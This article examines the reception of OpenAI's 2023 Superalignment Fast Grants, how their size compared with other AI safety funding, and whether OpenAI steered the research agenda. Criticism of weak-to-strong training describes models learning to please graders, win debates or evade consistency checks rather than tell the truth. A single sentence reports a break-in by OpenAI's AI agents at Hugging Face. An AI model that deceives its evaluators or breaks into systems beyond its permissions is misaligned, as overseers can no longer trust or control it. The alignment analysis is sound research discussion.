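# Reception and criticism of the OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants

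## What the grants offered and how they were first received

The Superalignment Fast Grants were a $10 million program for outside research on keeping very capable AI systems safe. OpenAI launched them on 14 December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The money was for work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's term for the harder problem of aligning a system much smarter than the people trying to align it, and was also the name of the team behind the program.

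OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

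### The problem behind the program

In 2023, developers usually aligned chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's announcement of the program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gives an example where they could not. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run. Asking the model about the code would not solve the problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk to machine learning researchers, team member Burns (2023) pointed out that people who cannot follow the code cannot check the model's answers about it either.

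The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), was released on the same day as the grants. No superhuman model existed to test, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They trained a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 on correct labels for a language task, had it label further examples, with some errors, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, so it had not merely copied the supervisor's answers, but it did worse than a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

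Burns said in the talk that a supervisor with about 60% accuracy could train GPT-4 to more than 80%, if the training also encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its blog post about the paper, that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. This is a serious gap, since RLHF relies on human preferences. In the same post, OpenAI presented the grants as a way to get more researchers working on the problem.

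### The terms

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, from a fund of $10 million, to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Students with larger computing needs could apply for an ordinary grant. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. On the program page, OpenAI set a deadline of 18 February 2024 and promised answers within four weeks of it.

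In his talk, dated five days before the launch, Burns said to expect $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work following up on the paper. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants, which accounts for most of the increase from $7 million to $10 million. This was probably better for people new to the field, because a grant pays in advance for the salary and computers they would have needed to compete for a prize. The grants also covered much more than the paper's topic.

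OpenAI listed three research directions of particular interest:

- Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of how a strong model behaves when it is trained on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, as in the GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiment.
- Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model, as opposed to what it outputs. OpenAI's example of a use for it was an AI lie detector.
- Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people evaluate the outputs of other AI systems, on tasks too complex to check unaided.

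OpenAI also invited work on honesty, adversarial robustness (whether a model still behaves well when someone tries to trick it), tests for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produces its answer).

### The case for newcomers

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". It had made a similar appeal when it founded the team, calling superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and saying that experts from outside alignment would be critical to solving it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another team member, told new researchers "we want to fund you!" in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a note published on launch day on a personal site, For Our Posterity.

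Burns made the argument in the most detail. Some earlier alignment work was theory about future systems, with no experiments to correct it. Other work used experiments on current models but mostly did not address problems that would arise only with smarter systems. Burns argued that weak-to-strong experiments let an ordinary machine learning researcher study a future problem with current tools. They need little computing power or setup, and ideas from neighboring areas such as robustness might carry over. Burns added that a researcher could find the question interesting without caring about alignment.

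Skills from outside alignment research are useful only as far as the experiment resembles the real problem, and Burns identified a difference between the two. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, but nobody has trained GPT-4 to predict GPT-2's mistakes. Copying the supervisor's errors may therefore be a much bigger problem with superhuman models than it is in the experiment. A newcomer who treats the setup as one more benchmark could raise the score with a method that fails because of this difference, which someone who has thought about alignment for years is more likely to notice.

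This makes contact between newcomers and experienced researchers rather important. In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI said it would invite grantees to a shared Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and would arrange office hours. This plan offered more support than funding alone, though less than supervision.

Research funding for a graduate student normally passes through the university. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing half of the fellowship directly to students, because it wanted them, and not "other intermediaries", to decide how to use the computing. This fits the appeal to newcomers, since a student whose adviser works on something else may have no claim on the lab's computers for an alignment project. With $75,000 for computing, the student would not need to ask. The arrangement also gives advisers, who might have stopped a bad experiment,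 less say over experiments. The fellowship was for one year "in the first instance", and OpenAI hoped to continue it if it went well.

Counting the first-time alignment researchers among the grantees would show how many newcomers OpenAI had recruited, but not whether recruiting them was worth the money. Better evidence of success would be how many of them still worked on alignment a year or two after the money ran out, and whether established researchers built on their results. Even then, a person keen enough to apply might have entered the field anyway, so it would be useful to compare the grantees with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If far fewer of those applicants took up alignment, the money probably made the difference. For the computing payments, it would help to know whether fellows ran experiments that their advisers' labs would have refused to pay for.

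### First reactions

Very few people published opinions of the grants in the weeks after the launch, and most of those opinions were short and favorable.

The warmest response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #43*, an issue of a widely read AI newsletter. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for "stepping up" and for using a fast-grants system, hoped that funders could refine the approach and scale it up, and ended with "Your move, Google and Anthropic." These three sentences appeared in a list of opportunities and job openings, and they praised the money and the format but not the research. In the same issue, Mowshowitz called the weak-to-strong paper welcome but underwhelming and expressed "high skepticism" about the team's path.

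The format takes its name from Fast Grants, a program for Covid-19 research that Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, helped to start in 2020. XAGI Labs' *$1e7 for Superalignment* (2023), a digest of online discussion from launch day, described Leike's initiative as inspired by it. The format keeps applications short and decisions quick so that researchers can spend their time on research. OpenAI's four-week turnaround was very quick compared with government science funding but ordinary for alignment funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had long supported small alignment projects, had a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues stated in its payout report. OpenAI's four weeks also began only when applications closed, so a person who applied on the first day could wait three months for an answer. Quick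 decisions on sums as large as $2 million were less common.

Anthropic backed a shared fund 19 months after Mowshowitz's challenge to competitors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025. OpenAI later gave it $7.5 million.

The other early endorsement came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors had paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Yadav (2023) shared the terms without comment on the movement's main forum, in *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. A commenter urged effective altruist organizations and independent researchers to apply, because the movement was growing, might run short of funds, and would need money from outside its own community. That is a good reason to apply to almost any outside funder, and it involves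 no judgment of OpenAI's plan for alignment. In the only other comment, a reader corrected the post, saying that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization.

Press coverage added little to OpenAI's announcement. McKay's article for the trade site Maginative, *OpenAI Believes Superhuman AI Could Emerge Within the Decade*, called the grants "generous" and otherwise restated the announcement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* confused the grants with a separate OpenAI program that offered $10,000 to $100,000 for research on AI agents. Neither article quoted anyone from outside the company.

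MIT Technology Review did speak to an outsider, the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, but about the team's experiments rather than the grants, which its report mentions in the next paragraph. "I applaud OpenAI for their effort," he said in the report, which the news aggregator AIPressRoom reposted as *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to*. He was pleased to see OpenAI move from speculation to testing, but doubted that alignment could work on abilities that researchers do not yet know about.

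The call for applications spread more widely than commentary on it. Research offices at Northwestern University in Illinois and the University of Nairobi in Kenya both circulated the call to their staff. This audience suited a program looking for newcomers, but the deadline notices don't show what anyone there thought of the program.

### The dispute over the application form

The only real disagreement during the launch period was about the application form. In a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a blogger proposed that OpenAI add a question to make applicants think harder, before applying, about an issue the blogger believed the field was neglecting. The blogger thought other alignment funders should consider the idea too, including Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

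A commenter replied that this would turn a fast grants program into "an NIH process", referring to the US National Institutes of Health, whose applications are long and whose reviews take months. The commenter argued that an application form should include only questions that help the funder pick out the best applicants quickly, and that it is the wrong place to get applicants to reflect. The commenter also thought that the blogger had badly underestimated the burden of the extra work.

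The two were really disagreeing about what an application form is for. If it is there to select people, a new question is useful only if the answers would change who gets funded. The blogger could reply that applicants also learn from a form, including the many who will be turned down, and that a program full of newcomers has more to teach than most. But an extra question means more work for every applicant, and probably more for newcomers than for others. *Grant applications and grand narratives*, a 2023 forum post about grant forms in general, argues that people who know the grantmakers less well do not know where to stop explaining, and that funders may lose good proposals as a result. The writer, who had applied for grants, had felt able to keep an answer short only because of a good sense of what the judges wanted and a promise of follow-up questions.

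OpenAI's advice was closer to the commenter's position. OpenAI told applicants to keep the main application short, and that "concrete, clear, and concise wins the day", though it also asked them to think about and explain why their project mattered for alignment. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025, it similarly asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest.

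## How $10 million compared with other funding

In 2023, $10 million was a lot of money for alignment research. A survey of AI safety funding on the Effective Altruism Forum, compiled mostly from funders' public records, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on the field that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $4.3 million. OpenAI's pledge was about 22% of Open Philanthropy's spending and about 12% of the three funders' combined $80 million.

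The field had also just lost a large funder, the FTX Future Fund. The fund gave AI safety projects an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022, then closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. OpenAI's pledge was about a third of that $32 million.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | OpenAI's $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all AI safety | about $46 million | 2023 | 22% |
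| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | 2023 | 33% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | 2023 | 233% |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $10 million | announced October 2023 | 100% |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF), AI safety program | $20 million | 2023 and 2024 | 50% |
| Open Philanthropy, academic deep-learning projects | $15.7 million | earlier grants | 64% |

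The amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the NSF program, for example.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced its own $10 million fund seven weeks before OpenAI launched the grants. OpenAI therefore had a part in both programs at once, but they were mostly for different work. The Forum wanted better ways to test models and to probe them for dangerous behavior. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* later reported more than $5 million in grants to 11 projects, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

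### What the money could buy

The $10 million would pay for five grants at OpenAI's maximum, 100 at its minimum, or 66 graduate fellowships. Even the minimum of $100,000 was four times the Long-Term Future Fund's median AI safety grant of $25,000, and it equalled the median at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy's median was about $257,000. OpenAI's grants were therefore similar in size to those of the larger funders, which mostly support organizations and labs. This is a little odd for a program that wanted newcomers, since small grants let a funder try out more people. According to its payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund made 141 grants with $5.4 million in the 11 months to March 2024, which would have covered only 53 of OpenAI's smallest grants. But a professor moving into alignment usually has students and computing to pay for, and $25,000 would cover little of that.

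OpenAI also got more research for each dollar than some funders do. Universities add a charge for buildings and administration to most research grants. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* capped this charge at 10% of a project's direct costs. At that cap, $1 million of research costs the funder $1.1 million, compared with $1.5 million at the 50% rate that is common for US government grants. Part of the saving came at the expense of universities, which had to cover the rest of their overhead from other sources.

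Comparing the pledge with annual budgets makes it look larger in one way, because OpenAI had promised a single round, while researchers could expect Open Philanthropy to make new grants the next year and the year after. OpenAI also allowed projects to last several years, with some paid annually after a short review. If grantees spent the $10 million over two years, they spent $5 million a year, or about 11% of Open Philanthropy's 2023 figure.

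That adjustment goes too far because Open Philanthropy also makes multi-year grants. The forum survey counted an $11 million, five-year grant to CHAI, an alignment research center at Berkeley, entirely in 2021. Comparing only new commitments is fairer. On that basis, OpenAI added about an eighth to what the three funds committed in 2023 and would add nothing in later years unless it ran the program again.

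Open Philanthropy's total also covered much besides alignment experiments. In 2023 it included $6.9 million for Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and $4 million in general support for the Center for AI Safety. The $15.7 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for academic work on deep learning is more comparable to OpenAI's offer, and OpenAI's pledge was nearly two-thirds as large. The $15.7 million went to projects led by at least 23 researchers, mostly at universities.

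The survey may have missed some of Open Philanthropy's spending, in which case 22% is too high. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reported committing $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. OpenAI's $10 million pledge was 6% of that. Some of the difference between the two totals is presumably growth between the two years, and some is probably due to which grants each total includes.

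### Whose money it was

OpenAI did not say how much of the money came from Schmidt, nor did Aschenbrenner when he thanked Schmidt on launch day. The "at least half" figure comes from the reader who corrected Yadav's forum post, and neither OpenAI nor Schmidt has publicly confirmed it.

The accounts of the OpenAI nonprofit, the charity that controls the company, provide some circumstantial support. The nonprofit reported contributions of $5,023,159 on its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. It received $1,611 in 2022 and $4,433 in 2024. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists contributions of $3,066 for 2021. The 2023 total is about half the value of the grant program, which launched that year. But US charities do not have to disclose their donors publicly, and this money could have come from someone else or been for another purpose.

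Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a site that helps charities find funders, lists 14 "Superalignment Research Grants" from the nonprofit, worth $4.93 million in total. The largest were $950,000 each, to Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and the smallest was $102,000. Kindora dates them to 2025, but they almost certainly belong to 2024, because together with the other grants under the same date they add up to exactly $7,610,333, the amount the nonprofit reported on its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

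These grants come to about half the pledge, but the full total may be higher. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organizations in 2024, so the student fellowships and any grants abroad must have been funded from another source. Later installments of multi-year grants would appear in subsequent returns.

If the $5.02 million was Schmidt's, it would have covered every superalignment grant on the list. OpenAI's own share might then have paid for fellowships, foreign grants and later installments, or OpenAI might not have spent all of it. No public information shows whether this happened. The answer affects how much credit OpenAI deserves, because Schmidt might have paid for safety research without OpenAI. He later funded such research through Schmidt Sciences, another of his philanthropic organizations, which set up its own $10 million AI safety program.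 OpenAI provided access to its models for that program.

### Whether it filled a gap

The money would have been more useful in areas that other funders neglected. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for 2024 totaled $28 million, according to one analysis, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves. This left about $9 million for all other technical directions, including interpretability and scalable oversight. OpenAI's $4.93 million would have increased that amount by more than half, and the full $10 million would have more than doubled it. The Frontier Model Forum was also paying for evaluations, so OpenAI's choice of other priorities looks sensible.

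The gap may not have been so large. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023, the month before the launch, while OpenAI's grant to the same group was $250,000. Open Philanthropy's earlier academic grants had also covered interpretability, honesty and better use of human feedback, all close to topics on OpenAI's list. And a funder may give less to a subject because it has seen few good proposals, a problem a second funder would share.

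Seven of the 13 institutions that received superalignment grants had also housed projects in Open Philanthropy's $15.7 million program: Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton, Cornell, Michigan, the University of Texas at Austin and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. They received $2.7 million of the $4.93 million. The money may have gone to different labs, but OpenAI was often paying for work at institutions where alignment research already had a funder. Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Virginia, Pennsylvania and Washington University in St. Louis had no projects in that program, and they received nearly $2 million.

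OpenAI also invited work on evaluations, so some of the $4.93 million may have gone to the kind of research that Open Philanthropy already favored. Kindora's list can't confirm this because it doesn't include project topics. The grants most plausibly filled a gap in weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had only just introduced as a research topic and other funders had hardly had time to support.

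### The grants and OpenAI's own wealth

Commentators at the launch did not press the obvious complaint that $10 million was very little for OpenAI. Journalists made a similar comparison two years later, about different grants. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called the foundation's gifts to 208 community groups "a small fraction" (about 0.03%) of its stake in OpenAI, then worth roughly $130 billion.

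Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, a thousand times the value of the $10 million grants program. If Schmidt paid for half of the program, OpenAI's share was one two-thousandth of the investment. These ratios are good evidence that OpenAI could have afforded more, but weak evidence that the program was too small. Microsoft's money was for building and running models over several years, and the right size for a grants program depends on how many good projects there are to fund.

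OpenAI's spending on its own safety researchers is a more useful comparison. The forum survey estimated this at between $2.9 million and $20 million a year, by guessing the size of the team and doubling the salaries to cover other costs. At that rate, the $10 million in grants would have paid for between six months and three and a half years of in-house safety work. The estimate is very rough, and it allows little for computing, though OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a great deal of it.

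The $10 million was a large commitment for the nonprofit that paid the grants. The nonprofit reported total assets of $22.7 million at the end of 2023, though this didn't reflect the market value of its interest in the company. The complaint that the grants were too small is therefore fair to the company, which was raising billions, but much less fair to the nonprofit.

It is hard to say whether a larger program would have achieved more, because doubling OpenAI's budget would not have doubled the number of experienced researchers who could lead and mentor others. The survey's author suspected that these researchers were scarcer than money. SERI MATS, a mentoring program for new alignment researchers, accepted only about 60 of roughly 460 applicants for its summer 2023 round, although the program cost less than $1 million.

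### The growth in funding since

By 2026 a $10 million program was small. Coefficient Giving reported that it had more than doubled its AI safety commitments to $351 million in 2025 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The other figures below come from a digest of AI safety funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, and many are estimates. The digest's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is about $400 million, based on a different count of its grants.

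| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

If the forecasts are right, OpenAI's $10 million would equal about 1% of Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026 and well under 1% of the table's total. Some of the forecasts are shaky. For example, the figure for Longview, which mainly advises large donors, is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first.

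The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that paid the superalignment grants, under a new name. The digest's forecast of $250 million for the foundation's AI work is more than 30 times what the foundation gave to all causes in 2024. The digest bases this forecast on the $130 million the foundation had already granted and its plan to give away $1 billion in total in 2026. The AI work also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so alignment researchers will receive only part of the money. The foundation has committed $25 billion in the longer run to health research and reducing the risks of AI, but had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

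Single grants have grown as well. Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution wrote in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The base alone is more than ten times the whole superalignment program. Resolution wants the money to bring rigorous alignment research closer to "even footing with the frontier labs", which can pay far more for staff and computers. Resolution received an answer six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving.

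Coefficient Giving made another, more directly comparable grant when it approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. OpenAI had offered the same amount in 2023, also to attract talented people from outside the field. Coefficient Giving approved its grant 12 days after the first conversation.

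None of this makes the 2023 pledge small for its time. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to a young field than money in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. If that is true in 2026, it was probably true in 2023, when much less money was available. But the argument is about organizations that keep growing, and a lab with one OpenAI grant could hire for the long term only if it expected another.

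## Who set the research agenda, and whether that compromised the work

OpenAI decided what the grants were for and, as far as outsiders can tell, who received them. This gave it a lot of influence over which questions grantees studied. It had much less control over the research once a grant had begun, and there is no public evidence that it changed anyone's findings. The more serious worry is therefore agenda steering, which can happen even if a funder never interferes with the findings.

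### Choosing the topics and the winners

OpenAI ended its list of research directions with "including but not limited to" and a few more examples, so other technical topics were eligible. But it did not say how it would divide the money between topics, or whether a project outside the list had to be better to win a grant. This gave applicants a reason to pick a listed topic, or to describe existing work in the list's terms. Since applicants had to explain why their project mattered for alignment, a researcher who thought OpenAI had misunderstood the problem would have had to argue this to the company.

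The program also covered only technical research, which excluded studies of whether companies should build superhuman AI at all. OpenAI called alignment "solvable with a concerted effort", and it had a commercial reason to hope so, because the case for building such systems would be much weaker if nobody could align them.

OpenAI made weak-to-strong generalization easier to study than the other topics by releasing the code for its experiments. Burns and colleagues wanted to help other researchers get started. Sharing code is good practice and lets critics check the work, but it also attracts researchers to experiments that already exist. A lab can also steer research without giving grants. Anthropic's alignment team, for example, published a collection of open problems, *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, because outside researchers often struggled to work out what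 AI developers would find useful. Some of this steering is welcome, because newcomers have to get their first ideas from somewhere.

OpenAI did not name the reviewers, publish scoring criteria, or say whether Schmidt or any outside experts would help choose the winners. A commenter on Yadav's post said only that OpenAI was administering the program. The launch page credits 18 contributors, including Burns, Izmailov and Leike, who all co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. If they also read the applications, they were judging proposals to extend or challenge their own work. They would have known the subject very well but also had an obvious bias.

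Selection is the hardest kind of influence to check because outsiders can't see rejected proposals. If OpenAI had turned down every project that began from doubts about its approach, the resulting papers would look the same as if nobody had proposed such a project. A count of applications and awards by topic would help distinguish the two cases.

### Influence during the research

Grantees had to send OpenAI a brief progress email every quarter, which is too little for OpenAI to direct an experiment. The emails could have mattered more for the multi-year projects that OpenAI paid annually after a short review, since that review presumably included them. OpenAI did not say whether a disappointing result or a change of direction could end the funding.

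The shared Slack workspace and office hours probably gave OpenAI more influence than the emails did. OpenAI hoped grantees would use Slack to exchange ideas and "intermediate updates", so its staff could hear about results before publication and comment on what to try next. It described this as an invitation, and did not say whether its researchers could build on unpublished ideas they read there. OpenAI was paying the grantees it advised, which made this different from the usual way scientists influence each other through conversation, although newcomers did need the advice.

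OpenAI said it hoped to continue the student fellowships. It said nothing about jobs, but a graduate student in machine learning would have known that OpenAI hired people with similar skills. Such a student has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, even if nobody there would hold a critical paper against them. The short fellowship adds to the pressure, because a student hoping for a second year would be writing up results while OpenAI decided whether to renew. OpenAI could have reduced this pressure by promising that renewal would not depend on what fellows found.

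Grantees' best protection was the requirement to publish their results or otherwise make them public by the end of the grant. OpenAI's published terms include no right to review papers first. Its own staff may have had less freedom. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported a complaint in 2025 about in-house economic research. However, a grantee whose method failed could meet the publication requirement by posting a short note that few people would read, since OpenAI did not ask for failures to get the same prominence as successes.

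### Doubts about OpenAI's approach

Steering researchers toward OpenAI's approach would help them if the approach was good, so the complaint depends partly on its quality. Mowshowitz, who was "underwhelmed" by the weak-to-strong paper, gave the most detailed criticism at launch.

Part of the debate was about how surprising the main result was. Burns and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious why strong models should outperform their weak supervisors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied that it was obvious and gave an example in which the supervisor's labels are the truth plus random noise.

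If a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p* = 0.6, whatever the question, a strong student cannot predict which labels are wrong. It can learn at most that each question's true answer is the more likely label, with probability 0.6. If it always gives the more likely label, it is right every time, even though 40% of its training labels were wrong. The same holds for any *p* above one half.

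But suppose instead the supervisor always makes the same mistake on a recognizable type of question, such as approving code that contains a well-hidden bug. The more likely label for those questions is then wrong, and a student that predicts labels well will give the wrong answer. The more systematic the supervisor's errors are, the less this kind of training can correct them. Burns's own warning about models copying human mistakes is important because people make many systematic errors.

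Mowshowitz's deeper objection was about these errors. Leike had suggested training a model to tell the truth on questions that people can answer, hoping it would stay truthful on harder ones. Mowshowitz thought this could work if the training answers were reliably correct and nothing else explained why people had approved them. With even a few errors, the model might learn to say whatever the grading system would mark as right, and those answers would differ more and more from the truth on unfamiliar questions.

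Leike also proposed combining weak-to-strong training with debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Mowshowitz expected this to produce a model that was good at winning debates in front of human judges, but not necessarily at being right.

Leike acknowledged that the main risk lies in using the method on questions nobody can check. This involves a "leap of faith on generalization", and a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking it. He proposed testing the consistency of a model's claims in many different ways, until lying successfully would require more ability than the model has. Mowshowitz agreed that such checks help, but argued that each one also favors models that have found some other way to pass it.

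The disagreement is about how much error in its supervision a strong model can overcome, which experiments can test. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had made its ideas concrete, and he expected the techniques to fail in ways that well-designed experiments would reveal. A skeptic could therefore support paying outside researchers to work on weak-to-strong generalization, as long as those researchers felt free to report that it didn't work.

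### The cost of a shared mistake

Researchers who rely on the same assumption can all be wrong at once. If five groups with unrelated approaches each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But if all five approaches need the same assumption about how models generalize, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the chance of any success is at most 20%. These numbers are made up, but the example shows why a field might want some researchers to ignore the leading lab's plan.

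OpenAI later made much the same argument. In its February 2026 grant announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it called for "uncorrelated" outside work that would still matter if the dominant methods stopped working, and for research that might not fit "any one organization's roadmap". In 2023, OpenAI had mostly invited outsiders to work on its own roadmap.

The 2023 program, however, covered more than one approach. Interpretability researchers can look for evidence inside a model even if weak-to-strong training fails. The pledge was also too small, compared with philanthropic spending, to redirect the whole field, but it could have had a much larger effect on researchers who were new to alignment and had no other funding for it.

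### The case against industry funding

Critics of industry funding often compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) sets out this comparison in detail. The paper predates the grants by three years, but it lists OpenAI among 14 "Big Tech" companies.

The history of the Council for Tobacco Research shows how a funder can mislead the public without falsifying results. In 1986 the tobacco industry boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but lawyers often decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. A duty to publish results would not have fixed this, because the bias came from the choice of projects.

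Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding sources they could identify, 77 (52%) had received money directly from Big Tech. The share was 58% both for those who had published on AI ethics (19 out of 33) and for professors working on AI in general, so the higher rate is not evidence of a special interest in ethicists. The data show that company money is common in AI research, but not that it changed what anyone wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intend to influence academics, but they argue that influence can happen without intent, because researchers adapt their proposals to what a funder seems to want.

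They describe four benefits that a company can get from funding academics, and these apply to the superalignment grants to very different degrees.

- **A better public image** is the easiest to see. Mowshowitz publicly thanked OpenAI for the program, even though Schmidt may have paid for half of it.
- **Power over universities** is unlikely. Even the largest known grants, which could matter a great deal to one lab, were very little for a university such as Berkeley.
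- **Influence over research questions** clearly applies, since the program existed to get more people working on problems that OpenAI considered important.
- **Finding friendly academics** who will support the company in public is possible, because the program put OpenAI in touch with researchers it might later ask for help. There is no sign that it used grantees in this way.

Schmidt's history gives some basis for the last of these concerns. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Intercept that he received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. They also say he cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding. Neither case involved alignment research, but both are good reasons to want to know what part he played in choosing the grantees.

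An important difference from the tobacco case is that the Council for Tobacco Research mostly avoided studying the dangers of its sponsors' products, while OpenAI paid people to study a danger that its own future products might create. A closer comparison would be a tobacco company that funded research on safer cigarettes but not on whether to sell cigarettes. That research might be honest and useful but still leave out the question whose answer could hurt the company most.

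Abdalla and Abdalla are less concerned about industry funding for technical problems than for ethics. Alignment research doesn't fit neatly into either category. Designing a better training method is a technical problem, but evidence that no known method works would be a reason to delay a product. OpenAI's funding is easier to defend for work on training methods than for research whose results could count against a release.

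### Philanthropy and AI company shares

Researchers who refuse company money may find that other funding also depends on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That increase depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

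This is a fair warning about the future, but a weaker defense of the 2023 grants, because Berger was projecting new donations, not describing what philanthropists gave in 2023. A donor who owns AI shares also has a different conflict of interest from a lab that runs its own grants program. The donor may be reluctant to fund work that would make the whole industry less valuable, but has no particular reason to prefer OpenAI's alignment method to someone else's. Philanthropic money can therefore protect a field from following one lab's mistakes, even if it does less to protect critics of the industry.

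### A fund that OpenAI does not run

Abdalla and Abdalla suggested that companies might give money to national funding bodies rather than to individual researchers. OpenAI did something similar in February 2026 with its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) grant to UK AISI's Alignment Project. OpenAI said its money would not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and would pay for more of the projects reviewers had already vetted.

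| | Superalignment Fast Grants | The Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the projects | OpenAI, through reviewers it did not name | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| OpenAI's share of the money | not disclosed | about a fifth of £27 million |
| Main subjects | machine learning topics close to OpenAI's own work | a wide range, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science |
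| Help beyond money | Slack and office hours with OpenAI researchers | optional computing and expert support |

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, chose 101 for full applications, and funded 60. One award went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems. They might have found it harder to see where their work fit on OpenAI's 2023 list.

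OpenAI's promise not to interfere is easier to believe because it joined after researchers had submitted their applications, so it could hardly have shaped those proposals. The risk of influence is a little greater in future rounds, since a fund that hopes for another donation has some reason to keep its donors happy. But OpenAI is one of many backers, and it would have to persuade a government institute to change its decisions.

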